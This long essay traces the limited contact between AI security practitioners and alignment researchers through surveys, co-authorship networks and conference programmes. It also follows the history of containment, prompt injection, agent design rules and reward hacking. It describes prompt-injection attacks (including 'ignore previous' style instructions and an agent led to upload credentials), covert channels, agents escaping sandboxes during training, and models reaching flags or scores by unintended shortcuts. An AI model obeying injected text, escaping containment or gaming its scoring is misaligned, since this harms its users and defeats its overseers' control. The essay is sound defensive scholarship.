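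More recent studies cover language models. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115 to quantify the interview findings. The questions covered what people use agents for, how well they understand what an agent does on their computer, and how they respond when it asks for permission. The last topic matters to both communities because both rely on human approval as a safeguard. But the study surveyed software practitioners in general, not security staff, and recruited them partly by convenience, so the percentages describe only the respondents.

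*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on 25 interviews with people in security operations centres, where staff watch an organisation's systems for signs of attack. The researchers kept the interviews open-ended because they did not know whether such centres used language models. They list six earlier studies of machine-learning tools in these centres, only two of which dealt with generative AI. Their study is about language models as tools for analysts, and an analyst can have firm views on whether to trust a model's summary of an alert without having considered whether an agent might leave its sandbox.

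No comparable survey of alignment researchers' views on agents seems to exist. The nearest substitute is a consensus document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It lists sandboxing, identity systems for agents, systems safety and better evaluations among the requirements for progress on agent safety. It also links the popular OpenClaw agents to both security and alignment concerns. Because a consensus text records wording that its contributors could accept, it doesn't show how many of them would put sandboxing first, or how many have looked up a CVE record for a sandbox.

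### A ranking by a mixed panel

*AI Security Priorities*, the research agenda that recommends joint threat modelling, is the best-documented attempt to collect opinions from both sides. Its twelve authors include Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, staff of the policy institute RAND, a researcher at the security company Palo Alto Networks, and three people from Irregular, a company that tests AI laboratories' models and defences.

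The organisers invited 30 people to scoping interviews and conducted five. At a workshop, 14 experts then rated the importance of possible projects from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated how hard each project would be. Eight of the 14 workshop experts worked on cybersecurity and AI, three on AI policy and national security, and three on both. The organisers did not record alignment research as a separate area of expertise, so nobody can compare alignment researchers' ratings with those of security practitioners.

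The panel gave its highest score to a US policy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Rules for what agents may do in their environment came third. The original project list had this item under "AI control", a term from alignment research for techniques meant to limit the harm a model can do even if it is working against its overseers. Provable ways to stop an unaligned model from taking particular actions, such as copying itself to an outside system, came tenth. Experts also disagreed less than average about the four agent projects in the final agenda. The standard deviations of their ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 points, compared with an average of 0.89 across all 68 projects.

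The exact order deserves little weight. Before averaging, the organisers converted the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If one of 14 participants raises a rating from 4 to 5, the project's average therefore rises by

$$\frac{100-10}{14} \approx 6.4 \text{ points.}$$

The first-place project scored 46.9 and the fifth-place project 41.0, a gap small enough that one panel member changing their mind could have moved the fifth project to the top. The scores still support the looser conclusion that this panel considered agent permissions among the most important problems.

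The organisers also ranked projects by cost-effectiveness:

$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

Agent permissions scored only 0.03 on this measure despite their high importance, so the work is hard, many groups are already doing it, or both. A shared vocabulary relating AI security to control and alignment scored a modest 15.2 for importance but made the cost-effectiveness top ten at 0.51. The experts apparently saw the confusion over terms as a smaller problem that would be fairly easy to fix.

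One project asked experts to consider a model that attacks the infrastructure hosting it. In the description, the model acts autonomously and, in brackets, "at the direction of an attacker". An alignment researcher would probably have written only "autonomously". Anyone who rated the project highly could have had either threat model in mind.

The organisers disclose substantial conflicts of interest. Irregular sells red-teaming (simulated attacks that test a defence), its staff helped design the method, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Another author co-founded a start-up that sells agent monitoring. RAND gave its independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to check the scoring for bias, which is a reasonable precaution but can't correct for any bias in who accepted the invitation.

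### One trainer's explanation

An Australian security trainer who used to work for the country's cyber-intelligence agency has tried to explain to alignment researchers why so few security professionals join them. The trainer argues that the two groups use "AI security" to mean different jobs. Alignment researchers mean protecting people from highly capable and possibly misaligned systems, while security staff mean protecting their employer from ransomware, privacy breaches, failed audits and bad publicity. In the trainer's experience, nobody pays security staff to work on the larger worries, though they do not reject them.

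The essay gives several reasons for the distance. Vendors have sold security teams so many disappointing AI products that the teams discount any claim about what AI can do. Practitioners also learn from security blogs, video channels and local conferences, where alignment researchers seldom appear. Employers decide what training to fund, and they respond more readily to regulation and liability than to arguments about catastrophe. The trainer therefore favours starting with compliance rules, because they lead employers to fund training, and people who take it may later become interested in the wider problem.

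In the essay, the trainer reports that students who build and attack a small model usually finish the course alarmed about AI safety. But the trainer has a course to sell, and the students or their employers had already chosen to pay for AI security training. An automated filter rejected the essay at the forum where the trainer submitted it, for reasons unrelated to its argument, so few alignment researchers are likely to have read it there.

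Some outside evidence fits the point about disappointment. *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026), from Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, analysed 556 transcripts from BSidesLV, Black Hat and DEF CON, three security conferences held in Las Vegas in 2025. It found that the average tone towards AI was sceptical at all three. But the method scored vocabulary, so it can't separate doubt about a vendor's product from doubt that AI is dangerous.

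The expert ranking fits the trainer's account less well. Most of that panel came from cybersecurity, yet it ranked agent permissions third and restraining unaligned models tenth. Perhaps security specialists share more of the alignment agenda than the trainer's students do, or perhaps the organisers' professional networks reached specialists who already shared it. The panel's first choice, deterring theft by foreign states, is a traditional security concern.

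### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship is a stricter test of contact than opinion, because co-authors have normally had to agree on what the problem is. A group of social-science doctoral students applied this test to AI safety in a draft study posted for comment. They chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, starting from landmark papers and checking their choices against reading lists compiled by experts. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

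In the students' network, each paper creates a tie between every pair of its authors. A paper with $n$ authors gives each tie the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

Two people who write a paper together, with no other co-authors, get a tie of weight 1. On a paper with 101 authors, each tie weighs 0.1, but every author has 100 of them, for a total of 10. Papers with many authors therefore still count for more than papers with few. The physicist Mark Newman's original formula has no square root and would give every author a total of 1 per paper, however many people wrote it. The choice of formula matters in AI safety, where laboratory papers can have dozens of authors.

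Over 95% of the authors belong to one connected network. The students then measured betweenness, or how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one type or place of affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of those in the top quarter for betweenness. Most of them had moved between institutions in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but universities held more central positions.

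The students also measured whether institutions prefer partners of their own type. The result was 0.087 on a scale from 0 (they mix as if at random) to 1 (they work only with their own type). The students describe AI safety as a "trading zone", the historian Peter Galison's term for a place where groups exchange goods and ideas without merging. In their version, universities, companies and non-profits trade knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while each keeps its autonomy.

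Commenters pointed out that 200 papers is a small base, and that one fellowship programme alone had contributed to about 185. Fellows often work with mentors from elsewhere and may list their university as their affiliation, which could make universities look more central than they are. The students accepted both points and planned to compare their results with a larger collection. The students also sorted institutions by sector, not field, so a security laboratory and an alignment laboratory at the same university would count as the same kind of partner.

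In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, so their result does not describe the gap between safety and security. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They built the author network from the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields.

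### What an 83% share means

Sociologists call the tendency to associate with similar people homophily, and one simple measure of it is the share of ties that fall inside a group. The raw share can mislead because group sizes affect it. Suppose that 80% of researchers belong to group A and 20% to group B, and that they choose partners at random. Both partners come from A with probability 0.8 × 0.8, and both come from B with probability 0.2 × 0.2:

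$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$$

Even if nobody prefers their own group, 68% of ties fall inside a group by chance. An observed share of 83% would be only 15 points above that. With two groups of equal size, chance would give 50%, and 83% would be 33 points above it.

Roytburg and Miller's author network contains 1,233 people who wrote only on safety and 1,003 who wrote only on ethics. With groups this close in size, chance alone would put about 50.5% of the co-authorship links among these people within a group. The separation between safety and ethics is greater than chance would produce, and their tests, which shuffled the labels and rewired the network, confirm this.

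The headline figure may leave out the people most likely to connect the fields, though. Another 2,328 authors, or 51% of the network, had written on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also give the in-group share for each field separately, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. For every tie that crosses between the fields, those shares imply 2.77 ties inside safety and 2.14 inside ethics. Together they give

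$$\frac{2.77 + 2.14}{2.77 + 2.14 + 1} \approx 0.831,$$

which is exactly the published total. The calculation has no room for a third group, so the mixed authors must either have dropped out or gone into one of the two fields. If they dropped out, the 83.1% describes collaboration among specialists only.

The finding about fragile bridges needs a similar baseline, because the concentration it describes arises mostly from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few brokers. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the top 1%'s share of these paths to zero in both the real and the shuffled network.

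The results for distance are also mixed. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. Among pairs within ethics, the share is only 15.0%, so by this measure ethics specialists are further from one another than from safety specialists.

### The missing study of safety and security

No study seems to have counted co-authorship between alignment researchers and security researchers. It would be hard to do so with Roytburg and Miller's data, because their filter counts some security work as safety and excludes other security work. Their safety keywords include prompt injection, jailbreaking, red teaming and AI containment, but they instructed the language model to exclude papers about protecting a system from traditional cybersecurity threats. A paper on prompt injection could therefore count as safety, while a paper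 on the operating-system sandbox that limits the damage might be excluded.

A sound study would need to label the two fields separately and report the share of within-group ties expected by chance beside the raw share. The correction would be large because security is a much larger field. The Australian trainer puts the number of cybersecurity professionals at about five million. Most of them never write papers, but if published security researchers outnumbered alignment researchers by even 99 to 1, random pairing would put 98% of ties inside a group. The raw share alone would then make two fully mixed communities look almost entirely separate.

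Even a good co-authorship study would miss many relevant people. Practitioners such as Snehal Antani and Evan Peña, who described agent breakouts to Axios, have little reason to publish papers. Conference programmes cover people like them better.

### Agents on the conference programmes

Talks about AI have become common at security conferences. Semgrep's staff labelled 2,295 talks from the three Las Vegas events in 2025 and 2026 and found that the share on AI rose by ten percentage points. Talks on both AI and offence rose from 23 to 47, while those on AI and defence fell from 19 to 17. Semgrep sponsors the events and sells defensive tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing this contrast, but it applied the same labels in both years.

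Black Hat (2026) announced over 100 peer-reviewed briefings for Black Hat USA 2026. Rousseau (2026), in *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, a preview for the agent-security company Straiker, counted 121 and judged 35 relevant to AI security. DEF CON is too large to count easily, with 874 sessions in 2025, but its AI Village section published a full programme for August 2026. *[un]prompted Conference* (2026) lists 53 talks at a meeting for AI security practitioners in San Francisco in March. Stanford (2026) held a three-day conference on real-world AI security in June, with 29 talks by academics, companies and a few alignment researchers.

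The table counts a session as an agent talk if its title or published description presents an agent, or the sandbox it runs in, as the thing to attack, protect or limit. Talks in which an agent only helps its owner find bugs or sort alerts do not count. The totals leave out posters, opening remarks and short open-floor talks.

| Meeting in 2026 | Sessions | Agent talks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
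| Black Hat USA | 121 | At least 12 | 10% |
| AI Village at DEF CON | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| [un]prompted | 53 | 14 | 26% |
| Stanford | 29 | 10 | 34% |

The Black Hat figure is a minimum because Rousseau's preview describes only some of the 35 AI briefings and does not list OpenAI's talk on the Hugging Face intrusion. The shares do not rank the meetings by interest, because Black Hat covers all of security while the others accept little besides AI. The 12 agent talks make up 34% of Black Hat's 35 AI briefings, the same share as at Stanford. Borderline cases, such as a talk on robots at [un]prompted, could change any count by one or two.

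The talks' subjects match the practitioners' written threat models. Almost every agent talk involves an outsider who deceives the agent or abuses its permissions. Four of the Black Hat briefings deal mainly with sandboxes. In one, engineers from the games company Roblox explain the layers of isolation they built around a coding agent after a hidden instruction led it to upload company credentials to a public site.

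A few posters at the AI Village come closer to alignment research. One measures how readily people approve an agent's requests without checking them, a weakness that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. Another is titled "AI agents escape their task horizon". The village introduced posters in 2026, borrowing the format from academic conferences, and accepted 34. Posters give researchers with early results an easier way to reach practitioners than a full talk.

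### People who appear in both worlds

The closest equivalent to these meetings on the alignment side is ControlConf, which Redwood Research and the non-profit FAR.AI held in Berkeley in April 2026. *Berkeley ControlConf 2026* (2026) lists information security professionals among the people the organisers wanted to bring together. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a summary of the event, reports about 200 attendees, describes them as researchers, engineers and policy professionals, and names eleven speakers. The number of attendees who worked in security is unknown.

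The number of people who belong to both the security and alignment fields depends on how they are counted. The first column covers the named speakers and poster presenters at Black Hat, the AI Village and [un]prompted. The second adds Stanford's conference, which was meant to mix the two fields.

| Who counts as appearing in both worlds | Three security meetings | With Stanford added |
|---|---|---|
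| A named ControlConf speaker who is also on a security programme | 0 | 0 |
| Someone known mainly for alignment or interpretability research who is on a security programme | At least 2 | At least 5 |
| An Anthropic or OpenAI employee who is on a security programme | 7 | 11 |

The two people in the middle row are Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who are known for interpretability research at Google DeepMind and shared a poster on agent failures at the AI Village. Stanford's conference adds Giles Edkins and Joe Needham, who spoke on models that recognise when someone is testing them, and Owain Evans, who spoke on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely. Counting this row requires judging what a person is known for, so another counter might reach a slightly different total.

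The employee rule produces the highest counts but the weakest evidence, because several of the seven are security staff at a laboratory. For example, Jason Clinton and Curt Barnard represented Anthropic at DEF CON, and two OpenAI engineers spoke at [un]prompted about securing code. They may pass what they hear to alignment colleagues, but conference programmes don't record whether they do.

The zero in the top row is also weaker than it looks. In 2026, by Semgrep's count, only 80 of the 1,480 speakers at the three Las Vegas events, or 5.4%, appeared more than once. If each of the eleven ControlConf speakers had the same 5.4% chance of turning up on another programme, the probability of finding none of them would be

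$$(1 - 0.054)^{11} \approx 0.54.$$

A result of zero would be more likely than not even if control researchers mixed with practitioners as freely as practitioners mix with one another. Complete speaker lists from several alignment meetings would provide a better test.

The four security programmes also share few speakers. Only six people appear on more than one, as far as the published names show. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger and Nicolas Lidzborski of Google spoke at both [un]prompted and Stanford. The other three are Heather Adkins of Google, Simcha Kosman of Palo Alto Networks and Yisroel Mirsky of Ben-Gurion University.

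Stanford's programme is the clearest example of both communities presenting at the same event. On its last day, Evans presented new results on misalignment in the morning, and John Sotiropoulos presented the OWASP list of agent risks in the afternoon. Still, only two of the 29 talks came from the three alignment researchers.

People who miss a conference depend on its recordings, and access to these varies a good deal. Semgrep found that 54% of the Las Vegas programme is never recorded. Black Hat filmed 101 of its 110 briefings in 2025 but took about seven months to make them public, and a pass for the 2026 event cost at least $2,495. Stanford links to a video for all but one of its 29 talks and to a paper for 18 of them. An alignment researcher without a Black Hat pass may hear about a sandbox flaw more than half a year after the practitioners in the audience, unless the speaker also publishes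 it elsewhere.

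## Four ideas traced from first statement to general use

Publications carry dates and reference lists, so they can show which way an idea moved and how long it took. Containment and prompt injection began as security ideas. Reward hacking began among alignment researchers, and the best-known design rules for agents began on a programmer's blog. All four eventually reached the other community. An idea that never crossed over leaves no citations to follow, so these four are a poor sample for estimating how often ideas cross over.

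### Containment

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described a problem that AI agents have since made common. His paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem* imagines a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to keep the program's owner from getting that data. The program might write the data to a file the owner can read, or encode a few bits in the amount of its bill. It might also vary its load on the machine so that another program can read a message from the changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information.

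Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson thought it impractical, since even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can leak data. He proposed that the customer should control what the program feeds into its permitted and covert channels. For example, the customer could work out the bill from a published specification, and the owner could only accept or refuse the job. A customer who found this too expensive could settle for limiting how many bits a channel carried.

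The link to AI came almost forty years later. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011; dated 2012 by later authors) defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for confining a superintelligent system more securely. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) brought the subject to a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) expanded it into engineering advice.

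The two papers borrow a good deal from computer security, including least privilege (giving a program only the access it needs) and defence in depth (using several dissimilar barriers, so that one bug does not open them all), both of which they recommend. Babcock and colleagues also searched the CVE list for common sandboxing and virtualisation products, and found that every major product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years.

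Their own contribution was to grade containment by how much it burdens researchers. Light containment includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, so most of today's agent sandboxes would count as light. Medium containment adds measures such as specialised hardware and constant outside supervision. Heavy containment might restrict a system to a few yes-or-no answers. They doubted that light containment would hold a superintelligence. They expected researchers to accept only light containment if they were aiming for less than human-level AI, but thought responsible researchers closer to human-level AI might well adopt medium measures. They thought competition would probably rule out heavy containment.

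Neither paper cites Lampson. Both build on Yampolskiy's earlier work, so Lampson's idea probably reached Babcock and Kramár indirectly. Lampson worried about a program that leaks data to its owner, whereas Babcock and colleagues worried about a program with aims of its own. They hoped that a working container would "bridge the cybersecurity, AI safety and machine learning communities". An early response, *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), cited both papers but judged the language of containment still too undeveloped for practical use.

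Among recent papers on building or testing sandboxes for agents, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, draws most clearly on earlier containment research. It calls the 2017 guidelines "foundational" and relies equally on security research about containers. Other papers use different sources. For example, *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a lightweight Linux sandbox for coding agents and cites 42 works, none of them by Lampson or Babcock.

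*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five sandbox products partly by their CVE histories, much as Babcock and colleagues had advised. Its background section cites recent AI safety measurements from Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute as evidence that models are becoming dangerous enough to need containing, and the paper labels its threat model with one of the Institute's categories. It does not draw on AI safety's older work on containers, and the background section mentions neither Babcock nor Lampson.

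*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Microsoft and Imperial College London, is the closest match to the 2017 advice. It treats the agent as potentially malicious and puts the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines isolated by hardware. The supervisor checks every file and network request and keeps a log that the agent cannot alter. Babcock and colleagues had envisaged "a high-privilege enforcer and a low-trust AGI process" on each machine, with monitors that the AI could not disable. Airlock's performance overhead also fits their medium category. It slows file operations by less than 15% and cuts network bandwidth by half or more, which Abdollahi and colleagues say has little effect on typical agent tasks.

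Abdollahi and colleagues were responding to OpenAI's reports of agents that escaped during training. Their threat model discusses covert channels without naming Lampson, presumably because every security researcher knows the term. Their work may resemble the 2017 paper because both teams started from an established security practice, not because they rediscovered the idea. For half a century, security engineers have kept untrusted programs apart from the code that supervises them.

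Missing citations are common within security research too. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorted 39 papers on agents' execution environments into 17 categories and found that papers in different categories rarely cite one another. Two of these literatures lack a shared vocabulary even though they study the same kind of flaw, a check that goes out of date before the program acts on it. If security researchers so often fail to cite related work in their own field, a missing reference to a 2017 AI safety paper is weak evidence of a barrier between the two communities.

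### Lampson's problem with capable agents

Lampson has new readers in AI research. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) cites him and names Yampolskiy's paper as an earlier extension to AI, but does not cite Babcock. Schroeder de Witt asks what changes when the program and its owner are both capable agents that can work out which secret would do the most damage.

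Lampson's cheaper remedy was to limit a channel's capacity. If each message carries at most $C$ bits and the program sends $n$ messages, then

$$\text{leaked information} \le C \times n.$$

That limit still holds for capable agents, but it may no longer limit the harm. Suppose that 1% of a clinic's patients have a diagnosis that could ruin them if it became public. For each patient, the answer to "does this person have it?" carries on average only

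$$H = -0.01\log_2 0.01 - 0.99\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits.}$$

A limit of one leaked bit per patient would protect nearly all of a 10,000-bit medical record, but that one bit could reveal the diagnosis. A strategic agent, unlike an ordinary program, has a reason to pick out that bit.

Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on leakage supports a claim about harm only if the sender is not strategic, the two parties have no shared way to settle on the same damaging fact, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the information in that fact. When the harm is spread over a whole record, ordinary limits often meet the last condition, and Lampson's reasoning still works. The argument matters most for agents that hold yes-or-no secrets.

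### Prompt injection

The start-up Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, more than four months before the attack got its current name. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and Preamble sent more examples the next day. Preamble's Jonathan Cefalu called the flaw "command injection", according to Wikipedia. The company kept its report private until 22 September, although its staff posted a preprint about the flaw early that month.

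By then Riley Goodside, who was experimenting publicly with OpenAI's GPT-3, had posted his own examples on Twitter. In one, the text that GPT-3 was supposed to translate into French contained an instruction to ignore the task and write something else, and GPT-3 followed it. AI Incident Database's *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) dates the post to 12 September, but Willison (2022) wrote on the 12th, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, that Goodside had posted "yesterday". The difference probably comes from time zones.

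Simon Willison gave the attack its name in that post. He took it from SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, so web developers could immediately see what sort of problem they had. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) said he knew of no reliable fix and pointed out a limit to the comparison. Developers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of text.

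The news spread among practitioners within days. On 16 September Hackaday (2022), a site for hardware and software enthusiasts, explained the attack and wrote that it "all started with a fascinating tweet" from Goodside. On 21 September *Towards Trusted AI Week 38* (2022), a newsletter from the security company Adversa AI, summarised Willison's posts and reported that people had already begun to use the attack. Preamble published its account the following day.

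Researchers then picked up the attack from the public discussion. In November Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro posted *Ignore Previous Prompt*, which they presented at a workshop on machine-learning safety the following month. They tested two versions of the attack on GPT-3, one that changes the model's task and one that makes it reveal its hidden instructions. They called their test kit a "prosaic alignment framework" and described GPT-3 as "misaligned" by hostile input, so researchers were using alignment terms for prompt injection within about two months of its naming.

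In February 2023 Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in a web page or email instead of typing them to the model. This made the attack a serious problem for agents, which routinely read such material and can act on it. The team presented the work to practitioners at Black Hat in August 2023, three months before publishing the reviewed version at an academic security workshop.

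Preamble and Goodside almost certainly discovered prompt injection independently, because Preamble's report to OpenAI was private. There is a little doubt because Goodside could have read the preprint in the days before his post. Willison gave people a name to search for and an explanation they could use, though he discovered nothing new about the model. Perez and Ribeiro measured a known attack. Greshake and colleagues added a new way of delivering it, which is probably the most important finding of the series for agents.

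### What the private report cost

Preamble received little of the early credit for discovering prompt injection. Hackaday's account began with Goodside, and the name was already ten days old when Preamble published. In *5 Years of Defending AI*, Preamble still claims the discovery but credits Willison with the name. It also says that in 2022 it designed a defence that marks each piece of text as trusted or untrusted. In April 2024, OpenAI researchers published a related idea, training models to give developers' instructions priority over text from tools. The similarity does not show that they took the idea from Preamble, and the question is hard to settle because Preamble's report was private.

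Willison's first post came 132 days after the report. Coordinated disclosure delays publication so that the vendor can prepare a repair. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* acknowledges that this flaw had no quick fix, so secrecy could only keep attackers ignorant for a while. That probably prevented little harm because, as Preamble points out, the models of 2022 had no connection to outside systems. Meanwhile, people building products on GPT-3 did not know they had a design problem, and other researchers could not start work on it.

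Cefalu saw the flaw as more than a web security problem. In a comment on the newsletter Latent Space, he listed prompt injection among the issues "that would affect even an Artificial General Intelligence" and signed as head of a company offering "AI Safety as a Service". Willison's name for the flaw associated it with web security, where much of the discussion has stayed. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a guide for users, called it "a frontier security challenge".

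### Four design rules for agents

Nobody could reliably stop a model from following instructions injected into the text it read, so designers began to limit what the model could do when it followed them. Four of their rules have become standard references.

The *dual-model pattern*, which Willison published on his blog in April 2023, splits an assistant into two models. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them by label, so the privileged model can tell the software to display "summary 1" without seeing the summary.

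Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google and ETH Zurich, described a system called CaMeL in March 2025. In CaMeL, a privileged model turns the user's request into a short program. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

In a June 2025 post, Willison introduced the term *lethal trifecta* for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent or no way to receive the data.

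The *Agents Rule of Two*, which Meta published in October 2025, allows an unsupervised agent to do at most two of three things in one session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or data, and make changes or communicate externally. Because the third item includes making changes, the rule also applies when a prompt injection causes an agent to delete files without sending anything out.

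Each contributor credited earlier work. Debenedetti and colleagues credited the dual-model pattern and fixed a weakness in it. In Willison's version, hostile text could still alter a detail that the quarantined model extracted, such as the address where the assistant should send a document. Their system, CaMeL, can catch this with a policy check because its interpreter tracks that the address came from an untrusted source. The protection reduces the agent's usefulness somewhat. In the revised paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

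Meta credited the trifecta and an older rule for writing browser code from Google's Chromium project. Willison welcomed Meta's rule but objected to a diagram that labeled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things "safe". In response, Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Willison's blog, which is not peer reviewed, thus influenced two of the largest technology companies.

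Wang and Zheng cite Willison's two posts and CaMeL in their account of Sandlock. They argue that confining a single process cannot break up the trifecta, because one legitimate step often needs all three elements. Sandlock lets a developer split a task into stages with different limits, so that the stage reading untrusted text has no network connection and the text never reaches the stage that has one. The operating system enforces the split regardless of the model's output.

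The trifecta is close to Lampson's problem. An agent with private data and an outside connection is like Lampson's program, except that untrusted content lets a stranger take the place of the program's owner. Wang and Zheng reached the idea through Willison's 2025 post and didn't cite Lampson's 1973 paper. The omission does engineers little harm, but a reader who knows only the recent posts might overlook covert channels. Sandlock explicitly excludes side channels, a related kind of leak, from its scope.

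In December 2023, alignment researchers Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a similar-looking design, in which a weaker, trusted model checks the work of a more capable, untrusted one. Their design guards against the model itself rather than the untrusted text that worried Willison. CaMeL would not remove Redwood's worry, because the privileged model writes the program that CaMeL runs. If that model had harmful aims of its own, only the security policy could stop it.

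### Reward hacking

Reward hacking moved from alignment research towards security. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues listed it among five practical problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess might disable its own vision instead of cleaning the room. Later that year OpenAI described an agent in a boat-racing game that outscored human players by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, without finishing the race.

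Containment researchers posted *The AGI Containment Problem* in April 2016, before *Concrete Problems* appeared. It includes a similar scenario, in which an agent playing a Mario game leaves its sandbox to get a higher score. During training, Mythos Preview did something comparable but more modest when it got around network restrictions to shorten its tasks.

In 2026 the term also appeared in work on sandbox security, with a narrower meaning. Marchand and colleagues built a test in which a model must break out of a container and read a hidden flag. They accept only an exact copy of the flag and write that this scoring "prevents reward hacking", by which they mean earning credit without completing the task. But during development they found four ways models had obtained the real flag without using the flaw planted for them. Two relied on default login details that the designers had left on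 the test machine.

Marchand and colleagues call such routes shortcuts. These shortcuts would also count as reward hacking under the 2016 definition, because the models got full marks in a way the designers had not intended. Strict scoring could not reveal them, since the flag was genuine. The team looks for new shortcuts by reading the transcripts of successful escapes.

"Reward hacking" still means reaching a high score by an unintended route, but the part of its meaning about training is often lost. In the 2016 sense, a reward strengthens the behaviour that earned it, so a model may look for a new trick after developers block the old one. A benchmark run only produces a score and doesn't change the model's weights. Some accounts of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face also name reward hacking as the cause. A practitioner who takes the term there to mean just cheating will fix the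 test and may not think to ask what the training rewarded.

The word "hacking" probably adds to the confusion. Security readers expect a break-in, but the robot with disabled vision did not break into anything. An agent that escapes a sandbox to raise its score is hacking in both senses of the word, which may be why the term has caught on in reports of escapes.

Other security researchers study related behaviour under different names. Rashidi reviews work on "scope creep", harmless actions that nobody asked the agent to take, which occurred at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. None of the access-control papers in Rashidi's collection covers it. Scope creep is a broader category than reward hacking, since an agent may do unrequested work when it has no score to raise. But researchers in both areas ask why an agent does more than its instructions allow, and a search for "reward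 hacking" would miss much of the security research on that question.

### The delays compared

The table gives the time from a first statement to a documented use by a different group or in a different setting. Someone may have used an idea earlier without leaving a record, so most of these delays are upper limits.

| Idea | First statement | Later use | Delay | Credit to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
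| Confinement | Lampson, October 1973 | Yampolskiy's paper on AI, 2012 | About 38 years | Yes |
| AI containment | Babcock and colleagues, July 2017 | Marchand and colleagues, March 2026 | 8 years 8 months | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Preamble's private report, May 2022 | Willison's post, September 2022 | 132 days | No; probably a separate discovery |
| Prompt injection | Willison's post, September 2022 | Perez and Ribeiro, November 2022 | About 2 months | Yes |
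| Indirect injection | Greshake and colleagues, February 2023 | Black Hat talk, August 2023 | About 5½ months | Same team |
| Dual-model pattern | Willison, April 2023 | CaMeL, March 2025 | 23 months | Yes |
| Lethal trifecta | Willison, June 2025 | Meta's Rule of Two, October 2025 | 4½ months | Yes |
| Reward hacking | Account by Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | Marchand and colleagues, March 2026 | 9 years 9 months | Term used in a narrower sense |

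The ideas that took longest to spread appeared before there was much to apply them to. Nobody in 1973 had an AI system worth confining, and in 2017 few developers gave a model a shell and an internet connection. Prompt injection and the design rules concerned products that companies were already selling, so engineers had an immediate reason to read about them. The differences in the table therefore reflect demand more than any reluctance to read the other community's work. It also helped that each of Willison's ideas had a memorable name and a free, dated page that anyone could cite.

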